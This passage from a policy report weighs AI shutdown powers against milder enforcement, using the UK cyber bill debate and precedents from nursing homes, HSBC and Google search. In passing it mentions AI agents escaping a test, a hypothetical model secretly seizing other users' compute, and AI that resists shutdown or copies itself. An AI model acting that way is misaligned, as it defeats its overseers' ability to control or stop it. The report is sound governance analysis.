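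A shutdown would therefore mostly harm customers who couldn't afford a second site, and a big AI developer is unlikely to be one of them. Both versions of the amendment included drills for operators and AI providers, but neither required the hospitals and councils using the data centre to practise working without it. The drills would have made a shutdown quicker but no less harmful.

### The government's reasons

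Parliament never voted on Sobel's amendment. When he presented it on 16 June, he said he would not push it to a vote, and Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) confirms that the three votes that day were on other proposals. Ministers rejected the amendment, giving different reasons in June and September.

In June, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the bill already contained what was needed. It lets the Secretary of State give directions to a regulated organisation if a breach of its computer systems, or the threat of one, endangers national security. Narayan said such a direction could require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". He called these powers a "backstop". The government side had also used that word in February, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network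 and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Narayan also agreed to meet Sobel and Ward to discuss the matter.

Andy Burnham's government gave a blunter answer on Friday 11 September, when the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). This is an argument that a shutdown would be futile, because the same models would keep running abroad.

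The government did not list disruption to hospitals, businesses or the public among its reasons. Narayan came closest when he said that the bill's powers recognised "the need for stability among regulated entities", but he was explaining why the government's own powers were proportionate and did not say that Sobel's would cause too much damage. The Lords minister who listed what depends on data centres did so to argue for protecting them against attack.

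The two reasons are compatible because Narayan's claim that the government could deal with a dangerous model and the Cabinet Office's claim that it couldn't turn AI off concern different tasks. An order to isolate a model protects the organisation that receives it, wherever the model runs. An order to close a data centre is meant to stop the model at its source, so it works only if the model runs in Britain.

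| Where the dangerous AI runs | What closing British data centres would achieve |
|---|---|
| Only in Britain | It would stop the AI |
| In Britain and abroad | It would reduce the AI's capacity, perhaps only slightly |
| Only abroad, while attacking British systems | Nothing, and it could weaken Britain's defences |
| Only abroad, while people in Britain use it | Nothing |

Clement-Jones's version would help in the last of these cases, because the minister could order the provider to stop serving Britain, much as Italy's order led OpenAI to block Italian users in 2023. Such an order is much less useful against an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

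The futility argument is strong for the AI models that most people use today, which run in many countries, but weaker for an attack from a single British site, the case Miotti raised. He mainly argued that the UK "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut down threats on its own soil. Sobel also argued that the power would be cheap, since only a handful of data centres would need new equipment and some already had it, while one serious AI attack could cost far more. That estimate covers preparing for a shutdown but not the cost of the shutdown itself to the data centre's other customers.

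A low chance of success also can't justify the refusal by itself. Suppose stopping a dangerous AI would avert 2,000 units of harm and closing a data centre would do 200 units of harm to bystanders. The closure is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of working. If copies of the AI abroad reduce the chance to 5%, the expected benefit is only 100 units and the government should leave the data centre open. But if the closure hurt nobody, even a 5% chance of success would justify it. A government that refuses a power because it would rarely work must therefore think the power has some drawback, and British ministers have not said publicly what it is.

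Fear of disruption is one possible reason for rejecting the power. Another is that hackers could take control of the shutdown equipment and turn off a data centre. In the same debate, several MPs warned that China could use hidden kill switches in imported buses and other equipment. The secure channels in Sobel's amendment would reduce the risk of hacking but not remove it. A third possible reason is industrial policy, since the government considers data centres crucial to its industrial strategy and investors might hesitate to build them where a minister could close them.

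The public record doesn't show whether any of these influenced the decision, only that ministers preferred a narrower measure. Worry about side effects would explain that preference, but so would a wish to avoid adding a new power to a bill that already had a similar one.

### How far the bill's own powers reach

Ward told MPs that Britain needed to be able to switch off dangerous AI systems and "currently we cannot". Narayan's reply suggests that the bill will partly change this, and the bill may go further than his example. Large data centres will be regulated organisations, so a minister could give directions to them as well as to their customers. In committee, the government side said that a direction could require any action necessary and proportionate for national security.

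The difficulty is that the organisation's own systems must be under attack or threat. An AI agent that broke into a data centre and used its machines would probably meet this condition. But if a paying customer's AI attacked somebody else from the data centre, the condition might not be met, because the data centre's own systems could be working normally. Sobel's amendment would have covered that case if the victim was an essential service and the AI was widely used.

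The bill's powers were also not designed with AI in mind. The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives in July, said that AI did not appear to feature in the legislation. General wording can help when technology changes quickly, but it doesn't require anyone to install equipment or practise for an AI emergency.

### New powers over AI suppliers

In September, while rejecting a shutdown power, the government proposed milder ones. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains the government's proposal for "vendor-related directions". These would let a minister order an organisation that provides essential services, or one of its important suppliers, to restrict, disable or remove another company's product. The minister would have to consider the order necessary because of a risk to national security, and proportionate to its aim.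 The text doesn't mention AI, but the power seems to cover a chatbot that a hospital buys from a developer, because another company supplies it.

The government took more care over side effects here than the supporters of the shutdown power had. The minister would normally have to consult both the organisation and the vendor before making an order. An order requiring action, such as removing a product, would have to allow a reasonable period to comply, in effect a wind-down period. The minister would also have to publish a notice of each order and report to Parliament every year, though some details could be kept secret for national security.

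In October the government proposed another amendment, on inspecting and testing AI suppliers. With the earlier powers, this gives the bill several steps.

| Power | Who would lose the AI system |
|---|---|
| Inspecting and testing an AI supplier | Nobody |
| Ordering an essential service to stop using a vendor's product | That organisation |
| Ordering an organisation to isolate a model during an attack | That organisation |
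| Closing a data centre or a widely used AI system (rejected) | All its users |

The steps could work together. If a test found a model unsafe, the minister could order power companies and hospitals to stop using it while everyone else kept using it. This would cause much less collateral damage than withdrawing the model, but the order would apply to organisations whose disruption can hurt the public most.

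This bill therefore seems to give Britain intermediate enforcement powers without the most severe ones. The worst an AI supplier could expect from these powers is to lose its customers among British essential services. Those customers might be a small part of a large American developer's business. Losing them would still be embarrassing, and other customers might leave too, but a developer that earned most of its money from the general public could tolerate it.

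However, the shutdown power would not have filled this gap well. A backstop power has to threaten the company that might break the rules, but closing a data centre would first hurt its owner and other customers, even if they had done nothing wrong, while the developer moved its work to another site. The power was better suited to emergencies. By rejecting it, Britain gave up a way to stop some attacks but lost little of its influence over how AI companies behave.

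Kidron proposed a different top step. Under her "red lines" amendment, the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, would have to approve certain AI products before companies could offer them in Britain. A company would have to show that its product could not, among other things, resist being shut down, copy itself in dangerous ways, carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure or help make weapons of mass destruction. Refusing approval would disrupt almost nobody, because no one can depend on a product that hasn't been released. But proving that a model lacks an ability is extremely hard, and if the Institute took that test literally, it might approve nothing. British users could also wait longer for new models or go without them.

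The question of a stronger power came up again in November, when the House of Commons business committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report with a chapter on a power to stop. To serve as Britain's strongest enforcement power, it would have to bind the companies that develop and provide AI, including those that serve Britain from abroad. A power over British data centres alone would solve neither of the government's problems, because the models could still run elsewhere and a shutdown would still disrupt hospitals that rely on those data centres.

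## Nursing homes, banks and Google: evidence from outside AI regulation

AI regulators have held their strongest powers for a few years at most, too short a time to show what happens to an enforcement threat over decades. American nursing homes offer a longer record. For about twenty years, the main federal penalty for a bad nursing home was to cut off its public funding, which could force frail residents to move. Congress added milder penalties in 1987, and federal auditors later checked how well they worked. In banking and the Google search case, officials openly gave harm to other people as a reason for holding back, which is mostly missing from the AI cases.

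### Nursing homes when expulsion was the main penalty

Two public programmes, Medicare for older people and Medicaid for people with low incomes, paid about half of America's nursing home costs in the 1980s. To receive the money, a home has to meet federal standards, which state inspectors check. A home that failed could lose its contract, which would usually put it out of business and force its residents to move.

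Dependence on nursing homes shaped enforcement from the start. Nearly 6,000 homes had applied to join Medicare by December 1966, but only 740 met its standards by the following July. Turning the rest away would have left many patients without care, so the government let in another 3,210 it judged to be in "substantial compliance". According to *Enforcing Compliance with Federal Standards*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1986 study that prompted the reform, regulators aimed from then on to improve bad homes instead of keeping them out.

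Federal records show 159 expulsions from 1980 to 1984, or about 32 a year among roughly 15,000 homes. State agencies reported 129 in 1983 alone, so the federal count may be too low. Regulators in six states estimated that 10% to 15% of their homes kept slipping in and out of compliance, which would mean at least 1,500 homes if the same was true nationally. According to the study, states rarely ended contracts because they didn't want to close homes and relocate the residents.

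*Medicare and Medicaid* (1987), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how individual nursing homes avoided expulsion. It covered 26 homes in five states, most of them chosen for repeated failings. Fifteen of these homes failed a total of 26 inspections badly enough to face expulsion unless they fixed the problems. Only three of those inspections led to expulsion; in most of the other cases, the homes made corrections in time. Two of the three expelled homes were readmitted within 76 days while still breaking some of the same rules.

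A regulation already required officials to expel homes that repeated a failing without a good excuse. GAO found 49 inspections where officials should have demanded an excuse, and they hadn't done so properly in any of them. Officials said expulsion was too severe for most repeated failings. Some also doubted it would survive an appeal, though they couldn't name a case in which a home had won on that ground. So fear of harming residents was mixed with doubt about the law, as in several of the AI cases.

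Many states had milder penalties under their own laws but didn't use them much. Twenty-six could fine a home, and half did so in 1983. Thirty-two could stop a home from admitting new residents, and 15 did. When asked for the National Academies study what prevented their penalties from working, 19 states named an obstacle. Eleven blamed administrative and legal delays, while only four mentioned harm to residents. Fear of side effects is a much better explanation for why homes were rarely expelled than for why states made little use of fines.

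### The penalties that Congress added

The 1987 law gave regulators several penalties short of expulsion.

| Penalty | What it does | Who else it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion (already available) | Ends all Medicare and Medicaid payments | Residents who have to move |
| Fine | Costs the home $50 to $10,000 a day | Residents, if the home cuts care to pay it |
| No payment for new admissions (expanded) | Withholds public money for new residents until the home fixes its problems | People who wanted a place there |
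| Temporary manager | Puts someone chosen by the state in charge of staff, money and procedures | Few people, since the home stays open |
| State monitor | Places an official in the home to watch it | Nobody |

Regulators could also dictate a plan of correction. Before the reform, the only federal alternative to expulsion was to refuse payment for new admissions, which regulators could do only where the failings posed no immediate and serious threat, according to the Federal Register (1994). Regulators had been able to use this power only since August 1986.

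The fine was meant to stop homes from correcting a problem just long enough to escape punishment. A home would owe money for each day it broke the rules, even if it had since complied. A House committee called this "essential to creating a financial incentive" to obey the rules all the time. But the regulations needed to impose the new penalties didn't take effect until July 1995, more than seven years after the law passed. A federal official blamed the delay on controversy and the number of public comments.

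### The 1999 review: penalties that never took effect

GAO's *Nursing Homes* (1999) tracked 74 of the worst nursing homes in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. States had referred them to the federal Medicare agency for punishment 241 times, or about three times each. The agency often announced a penalty and then didn't carry it out.

| Penalty | Times announced | Times it never took effect | Share that never took effect |
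|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for new admissions | 176 | 97 | 55% |
| Fine | 115 | 78 | 68% |
| Expulsion | 44 | 31 | 70% |

Withheld payments and expulsions usually didn't take effect because the home corrected its failings before the deadline. Most homes had 30 to 60 days to do this before the state referred them to the federal agency, and another 15 to 20 days after the agency gave notice. The agency would then drop the penalty, and a later inspection would find problems again. Of the 74 homes, 69 were referred to the agency again for possible punishment, some of them six or seven times.

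A home could profit from this without defying an order. It could save money on staff for most of the year, hire enough people to satisfy the inspectors when they complained, and cut back again afterwards. The threat was credible in the narrow sense that homes did fix their problems to avoid it, but regulators got only temporary fixes because those were enough to comply.

Fines should have closed this gap, but homes didn't have to pay while they appealed. The appeals board had too few hearing examiners, and its backlog had passed 700 cases by February 1999. One large Texas chain appealed 62 of the 76 fines it received in less than three years. By September 1998, the agency had collected only 37 of the 115 fines against the homes in the review. Some of the others may have taken effect later, so the 68% in the table may partly reflect delay.

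Practical problems also limited the use of temporary managers, who could have replaced a bad operator without moving residents. An intermediate measure like this needs staff as well as a law, and officials in three of the four states said they had no pool of qualified people to appoint.

Even expulsion was often temporary. The agency readmitted six of the 13 homes it had expelled, and three of the six returned to their old pattern. One in Texas came back under the same owner after about six months, and within another five months inspectors again found it harming residents. The agency also ignored a readmitted home's past record when deciding whether to treat it as a poor performer. GAO pointed out that expulsion could therefore benefit a home with a bad history.

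### The 2007 review: penalties too small to matter

After the first review, the Medicare agency introduced "immediate sanctions" for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) covers 63 of the original homes from 2000 to 2005. The other 11 had closed before or soon after the period began. Thirty-one of the 63 slipped in and out of compliance more than once, and 19 did so at least four times. All 31 harmed residents during the period. After fixing its problems, a home typically stayed in compliance for about four months.

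The share of the agency's fines that took effect rose from 32% in the first review to 86% in 2003–2005. But the median fine for failings that did not put residents in immediate danger fell from $500 a day to $350, although the maximum was $3,000. An official told auditors that the agency generally hesitated to fine homes more than $200 a day, partly because larger fines could bankrupt some of them. The official admitted that these amounts were too small to make homes "take notice".

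So the fear that had made expulsion rare also weakened the measure Congress had added to avoid expulsion. A fine that bankrupts a home forces its residents to move, just as expulsion does. The agency also rarely withheld payment for all of a home's residents, because that could leave too little money for their care. A milder penalty reduces the conflict between punishing the owner and protecting the residents but doesn't remove it.

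Medicare and Medicaid paid nursing homes about $67 billion in 2004, or roughly $120 a day for each of their 1.5 million residents. A fine of $350 a day therefore cost a home about as much as losing the public money for three residents. In a hypothetical case, a home that saved $500 a day by employing too few nurses would still be $150 a day better off after paying the fine in full. The 1986 study had advised that every fine should be more than the home had saved through the violation.

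The immediate sanctions were also less strict than their name suggests, because the agency had to announce a penalty at once but could impose it later. Twenty-seven homes qualified for an immediate sanction a total of 69 times, 18 of them more than once, and GAO found no record of a penalty in 15 of the 69 cases. A home could also avoid an immediate sanction if it committed a second serious violation before correcting the first, because the policy counted only violations separated by a period of compliance.

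In one Californian home, a resident choked to death when the suction machines lacked the necessary parts. Two days later, inspectors found no working suction machine in the building. The agency announced four times between 2000 and 2005 that it would expel the home, and fined it $193,780. The home was still open in November 2006.

Expulsion had almost disappeared by then. Regulations required the agency to expel a home that was still breaking the rules six months after an inspection. In the three states with clear records, the agency announced 118 of these compulsory expulsions and carried out none. Across all four states, the share of announced expulsions that took effect fell from 30% in the first review to about 1%. The earlier theory predicted something like this, because a regulator with a milder measure has less reason to use the drastic one. But the share could also have fallen because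 the agency repeatedly gave homes extra time to make corrections.

Officials said homes were rarely expelled because there were too few other homes nearby, moving was traumatic for residents, families wanted to live close to their relatives, and families and others pressed to keep homes open. GAO checked the first reason for four bad homes and found between two and 37 alternatives within ten miles of each. It didn't check whether these had empty beds, so some of the fear may have been justified. But the regulator could have checked this in each case, and regulators will tend to assume there are too few alternatives if they never count them.

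### What the nursing home record can and can't show

The reviews don't prove that the reform failed. Homes in the sample averaged about 1.8 serious failings each from 2000 to 2002, and 0.7 over the next three years. The national share of homes with such failings fell from 28% in 2000 to 17% in 2005. But GAO suspected that inspectors were missing problems, because the 2005 share ranged from 4% in Florida to 44% in Connecticut. The effect of the penalties alone is unknown, because nobody had a comparable group of homes without them and the 1987 law also changed the standards of care.

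The homes in both reviews were also among the worst in their states. *Nursing Home Reform* (Allen, 2007), testimony to Congress, attributed the remaining problem to a "small but significant share" of homes. Milder penalties may have worked well on ordinary homes, which auditors had no reason to study. This would fit the view that most companies obey the law anyway and that a regulator needs its harsher penalties for the few that weigh the gains from breaking the law against the penalties.

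It is also uncertain whether bigger fines would have fixed the rest. Federal officials thought higher fines were a good idea in some circumstances, but Leslie Norwalk, then acting head of the Medicare agency, said they "may simply not be very effective", according to California Healthline's *Report Finds Federal Penalties for Nursing Homes Inadequate*. Wisconsin offers some weak evidence that fines can work. In the 1980s the state fined homes under its own law and collected the money, and fewer of its homes repeated their failings than in the four other states GAO visited. Wisconsin's officials credited the fines, but GAO didn't test whether they were the cause.

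Repeatedly announcing closures and then cancelling them can weaken deterrence and also make an eventual closure more harmful to residents. Consumer Voice (2024), which campaigns for better long-term care, interviewed residents, families and the ombudsmen who represent them. Some thought regulators had withdrawn the threat so often that owners no longer believed it and told residents not to worry. If the regulator does eventually close such a home, the residents will have had little reason to prepare.

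### HSBC and the memory of Arthur Andersen

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that it had broken American laws on money laundering and economic sanctions. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. The bank had also sent about $660 million in prohibited payments through American banks, including some for customers in Iran and Sudan.

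HSBC agreed to pay about $1.92 billion and improve its controls. In return, the Justice Department agreed not to pursue the criminal charges it filed if the bank kept its promises for five years. Such a deal, called a deferred prosecution agreement, is an intermediate measure because the bank pays a large penalty but avoids a conviction that could take away its right to operate in the United States. The department did not charge any of the bank's employees.

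People feared a repeat of what happened to Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2002 the Justice Department indicted it for obstructing the investigation of Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had audited. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. Most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had never worked on Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

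Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division, said shortly before the HSBC settlement that prosecutors should consider the effects of a case on innocent employees and other companies. In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder went further, telling senators that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because charges could damage the national or even the world economy. After an outcry, he told a House committee in May that people had misconstrued his remark.

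*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, draws on internal Treasury records that the committee obtained after a long dispute. It concludes that the Justice Department's money laundering section recommended prosecuting HSBC, and that Holder and other leaders overruled it because they feared serious harm to the financial system. Republican staff were writing about a Democratic administration, and the committee never adopted the report. But Holder's and Breuer's own statements support its conclusion, so the HSBC case offers much better evidence of fear of side effects than anything in the AI cases.

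Fear for the economy was probably not the only influence. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee also concluded that the involvement of Britain's financial regulator had affected the decision. An ally's objections are a political reason for restraint, even when the ally fears the same side effects.

Nobody seems to have known how large the damage would be. The Justice Department asked the Treasury, which replied that it couldn't offer "any meaningful assessment", according to testimony by Treasury official David Cohen. Later events suggest the fear was exaggerated. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and regulators let them keep operating. Andersen was also unusually fragile, because an auditor's business depends almost entirely on its reputation and a convicted auditor could not audit public companies.

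The deferred prosecution let the department impose a record penalty when it might not have risked seeking a conviction. It is less clear whether the penalty was large enough to deter other banks. One analyst put it at about five weeks of HSBC's income, and the bank's share price rose on the day of the announcement. Investors had apparently feared something worse and thought a conviction was possible until the department decided against it.

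### Google's payments to its partners

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. In 2021 it had paid companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla more than $26 billion to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to ban such payments.

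Mehta refused both requests on 2 September 2025, for partly different reasons. He rejected the sale of Chrome mainly because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restrictions, so the remedy went beyond the offence. He also thought separating Chrome from the rest of Google would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". That is a concern about side effects, but he could have rejected the sale on the legal argument alone.

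Side effects mattered more to Mehta's decision on payments. He concluded that a ban would almost certainly do substantial harm to Google's partners, related markets and consumers, and that the harm could be crippling for some partners. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gets most of its revenue from Google and would have lost that money. A ban could have hurt partners more than Google, which would have kept the money, and many partners might have gone on using its search engine without being paid because their users prefer it.

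He ordered milder remedies for six years:

- Google may not make exclusive deals for its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini AI app.
- It must share some of its search data with qualified competitors.
- It must sell them search results and search advertisements while they build their own services.

In December 2025 he also limited contracts for default placement to one year, so that partners regularly get a chance to choose someone else.

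Mehta wrote that the rise of generative AI had changed the course of the case, because chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to answer questions that people once typed into Google, and their developers had the money to compete with it. This made him more cautious about drastic changes to a market that was already changing. But he also included Gemini in the ban on exclusive deals, to keep Google from using them to protect its position in AI.

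The judge said he would reconsider a ban on payments if the milder remedies failed to restore competition. That gives Google a reason to cooperate, as a backstop power should. But Google's partners will keep receiving the money in the meantime. Unless they find other income, a ban will hurt them as much in a few years as it would have in 2025, and Google knows the judge rejected a ban the first time because of that harm.

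Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

### A field test of tit for tat

These cases show what happened to particular penalties, but not whether companies behave better when a regulator moves up and down the enforcement pyramid in response to their conduct. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tried to test this in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). Using a survey of 999 large Australian businesses, they studied those that had dealt with enforcement by the national competition and consumer regulator. They asked whether the regulator had matched its treatment of each company to how cooperative the company was, and whether the company had complied better afterwards.

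They found little evidence that the regulator played tit for tat. Where it did, they found limited evidence that companies' behaviour improved. The result gives the theory weak support, since it relies on companies' own accounts of what they and the regulator did. It supports Baldwin and Black's objection more strongly, because the regulator had a range of penalties but apparently wasn't using them as the theory requires.

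The nursing home record points to the same weakness. Congress did give regulators penalties they were willing to announce. They announced hundreds against a few dozen homes, whereas before the reform they had often done nothing. HSBC's settlement and the Google remedies also show that officials who reject a drastic measure because of its side effects may still impose a substantial one if the law offers it. But a penalty deters offenders only if they expect to bear it, and many nursing home owners could expect to correct a problem briefly, appeal for years or pay less than they had saved. Ofcom has had similar trouble collecting its online safety fines.

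## Measures between a warning and a shutdown

Regulators rarely closed a bad nursing home, because its residents would have had to move. A regulator that worries about the users of an AI system can choose a measure that does not affect most of them, or it can prepare so that a shutdown would do them less harm. Either approach should make the regulator's threats more believable, but both take work before an emergency.

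### Correcting a model that people already use

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, sorted the ways a developer can restrict a model after release into five groups:

- limits on who can use the model
- limits on how much they can use it
- limits on what the model can do, such as a filter on its answers
- limits on what people may use it for
- shutdown, from taking the model off the market to destroying it

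A developer can combine these measures, and a regulator could order most of them. The framework borrows four stages from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, act and recover. Preparation matters most to bystanders. In that stage, the developer and its safety-critical customers agree on what will replace the model if it goes offline, and their contracts allow the developer to restrict the model.

In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, a developer lets customers send more requests per hour, and some use the extra capacity to run AI agents that destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a list it drew up beforehand, such as emergency services and energy companies.

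Much of the technology for such measures is already in commercial use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of controlling a model while people use it, based on the services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that at least one major provider already used the basic technology for 15 of them. For example, all four companies limit how many requests a customer can send, and Anthropic has a procedure for slowing, suspending and finally ending a customer's access. The ratings don't show whether these controls would withstand a determined opponent.

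People seem to stop harmful AI systems much less often than this technology would allow. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, cases of economic and social harm mostly lacked legal authority, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. Ansari looked only at four large providers, so Ansari's and Perez's findings can both be right. Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained who should coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep or when the system could restart.

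Companies have made some plans of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of 12 developers' policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. NVIDIA's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions returning to an earlier version of a model and holding regular safety drills. OpenAI had formal incident plans with on-call staff, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Even so, in July 2026 OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had escaped from a test. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls current practice across the field fragmented and sometimes improvised.

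### What each measure stops and whom it hurts

| Measure | What it stops | Who else it hurts | What it needs beforehand | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Nothing directly, but it makes breaking the rules less profitable | Customers, if prices rise | A maximum above the likely gain, and a way to collect | The company pays and carries on, or appeals for years |
| Personal liability | Nothing directly, but it gives a manager a reason to act | Users, if a nervous manager restricts too much | A named officer with real authority | The blame falls on someone who couldn't have prevented the harm |
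| Block on one capability | One kind of request | People who use that capability honestly | A tested filter or switch | Users rephrase their requests |
| Usage limit | Harm that takes many requests | Heavy users | A count of each customer's requests | Abusers open more accounts |
| Limit by customer type | Use by anyone outside an approved group | Honest users who aren't on the list | Identity checks | Attackers steal an approved account |
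| Freeze on new customers or releases | Growth of the problem | People waiting for the product | A definition of "new" | Existing customers keep doing harm |
| Return to an older model | Dangers that came with the new one | Customers whose software needs the new one | A working, tested older version | The older model has the same flaw |
| Outside monitor | Nothing directly, but it uncovers violations | Hardly anyone | Access and qualified staff | The monitor grows too close to the company |
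| Isolation of a workload | Contact between one AI system and others | People whose work relies on that connection | Separate machines and passwords | A copy is running elsewhere |
| Wind-down period | Sudden loss of the service | Victims of harm that continues in the meantime | A list of dependent users and a firm deadline | Users wait for an extension |

Fines and liability leave the service running, so fear of disruption gives a regulator little reason to avoid them. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for American law, suggests fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Each developer would also name an officer accountable for its safety plan and certify every year that it had followed the plan, with penalties for serious misstatements. Naming an officer doesn't make that person liable, but it makes blame harder to shift.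 British finance goes further by making senior managers accountable for important services, including any AI inside them, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026).

Anthropic proposes a freeze on new releases as the next step after fines. A developer that broke the rules could not release any more models covered by the law until it had corrected the violation. Existing customers would keep the models they already use, while the developer would fall further behind its rivals each month. This is a strong threat because models go out of date within months. The proposal is also convenient for a company that already earns a lot from its current models, because those would stay on sale. A freeze would not address a danger in an existing model, and Anthropic would allow limits on existing models only in extreme cases.

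Blocking one capability is more precise. The developer can change the model's service for every customer at once, much as Tesla repaired two million cars by software update without taking them off the road. Fable 5 had a mild version of such a block from the start. According to Perez, it sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so users still got an answer. But the stricter filter that ended the dispute in June also caught harmless coding work, and a regulator that orders a block should expect complaints about such mistakes.

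Usage limits work against harms that need volume, such as propaganda or mass scanning for security holes, but not when a single answer does the damage, as a recipe for a new pathogen might. Some limits also break customers' software. For example, if a developer reduces how much text a model can process at once, any program that sends longer documents stops working.

Returning to an older model may not be safe, because it may share the flaw. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model secretly takes over computing power that belongs to other users. The developer shuts the model down and refuses to bring back earlier versions until it has tested them for the same behaviour. Customers therefore need a fallback that comes from another supplier or uses no AI.

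An outside monitor causes the least disruption and can supply the evidence for a harsher measure. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes permanent teams of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). A voluntary arrangement is weaker than a legal duty because the company can end it when the evaluators become inconvenient.

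### Making a shutdown less harmful

Besides using these alternatives to a shutdown, a regulator can make the shutdown itself less harmful. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic measure if they know society can cope with the damage, and that this makes the threat credible. He is writing about threats directed at an AI system, in catastrophes where a government might cut off networks or electricity to stop it. But the same reasoning applies to a company that doubts a regulator would ever withdraw its model.

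Gruetzemacher offers no evidence that prepared leaders act sooner. The guilty pleas of Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas give that idea some support, because prosecutors can more easily seek a conviction when it won't close the bank.

For AI, identity checks may be the most useful preparation. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users in June because it couldn't tell which ones were foreign. If a developer knows which accounts belong to hospitals, an order can exempt them. But many hospitals reach a model through another company's software, and the developer sees only that company. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such intermediaries identify their customers and share the information. This reduces users' privacy somewhat, and monitoring individual requests reduces it more.

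Critical users also need something to fall back on. Shelby sorts a firm's uses of AI by what would happen if the AI disappeared. The firm might be able to switch to another model, or to continue more slowly with staff or simpler software. If it can do neither, losing the AI means losing the service. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." For example, a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers can cope without it while it still has a call centre. If the bank shrinks the call centre to save money, its written plan may stay the same long after it has stopped being realistic.

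British and EU financial firms already have legal duties to prepare for disruption. In Britain they must decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. A government could extend these duties to hospitals, power companies and councils, and require them to keep a contract with a second AI supplier. They would also need software that can switch between suppliers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that nobody should set up an AI system in a way that prevents a safe shutdown. Under this rule, a system set up that way should stop any safety-relevant work until someone has fixed the problem.

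Rehearsals show whether the fallback works, but only if the model's users take part, and the British shutdown amendments didn't require them to. A useful drill would cut off a hospital's access to the model for a day and count the delayed appointments.

Banks also offer a model for how suppliers could plan for a shutdown. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American law has required the largest banks to write plans, often called living wills, for how they could fail without disrupting the services that others rely on. If a bank doesn't fix a plan that isn't credible, regulators can limit the bank's growth. A similar plan for an AI developer could list the critical services that use its model, the replacement for each, and the order in which to move them. The regulator could block new releases until the plan was good enough.

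Someone has to check these plans together. In a made-up example, one model handles 40% of all requests, and rival models handle the other 60% while running at 80% of capacity. The rivals can take on only another 15% of all requests. If the first model stops, fewer than two in five of its requests can move to a rival, even if every customer has a contract with a second supplier. Unless the plan gave it priority, a hospital would compete for the spare capacity with people who want help writing emails. Shelby makes the related point that one firm can't see how many others depend on the same supplier.

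### A hospital network and a software firm

A hospital network uses a model to summarise patient records and sort referrals. A software firm uses the same model to find and repair security holes in code. Researchers then discover that presenting code in a certain way gets the model to write working attacks on other people's systems. The developer needs ten days to fix this.

In this example, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, attackers who exploit the flaw do 10 units of harm a day. The hospital network suffers 12 units of harm a day without the model until its staff have moved to a backup, which takes three days, and 2 a day after that. The software firm loses 2 a day without the model, or 1 a day if it loses only the security functions. The regulator has three options:

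- **Full stop.** Everyone loses the model at once, for ten days.
- **Block on security code.** Everyone keeps the model, but a filter rejects requests involving security code and stops nine attacks in ten.
- **72-hour phased stop.** Everyone except the hospital network loses the model at once. The hospital network keeps it for three days while it moves to the backup. During those days, attackers with stolen hospital passwords do a tenth of the usual harm.

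| Harm over ten days | From attacks | To the hospital network | To the software firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Full stop | 0 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Block on security code | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 72-hour phased stop | 3 | 14 | 20 | 37 |

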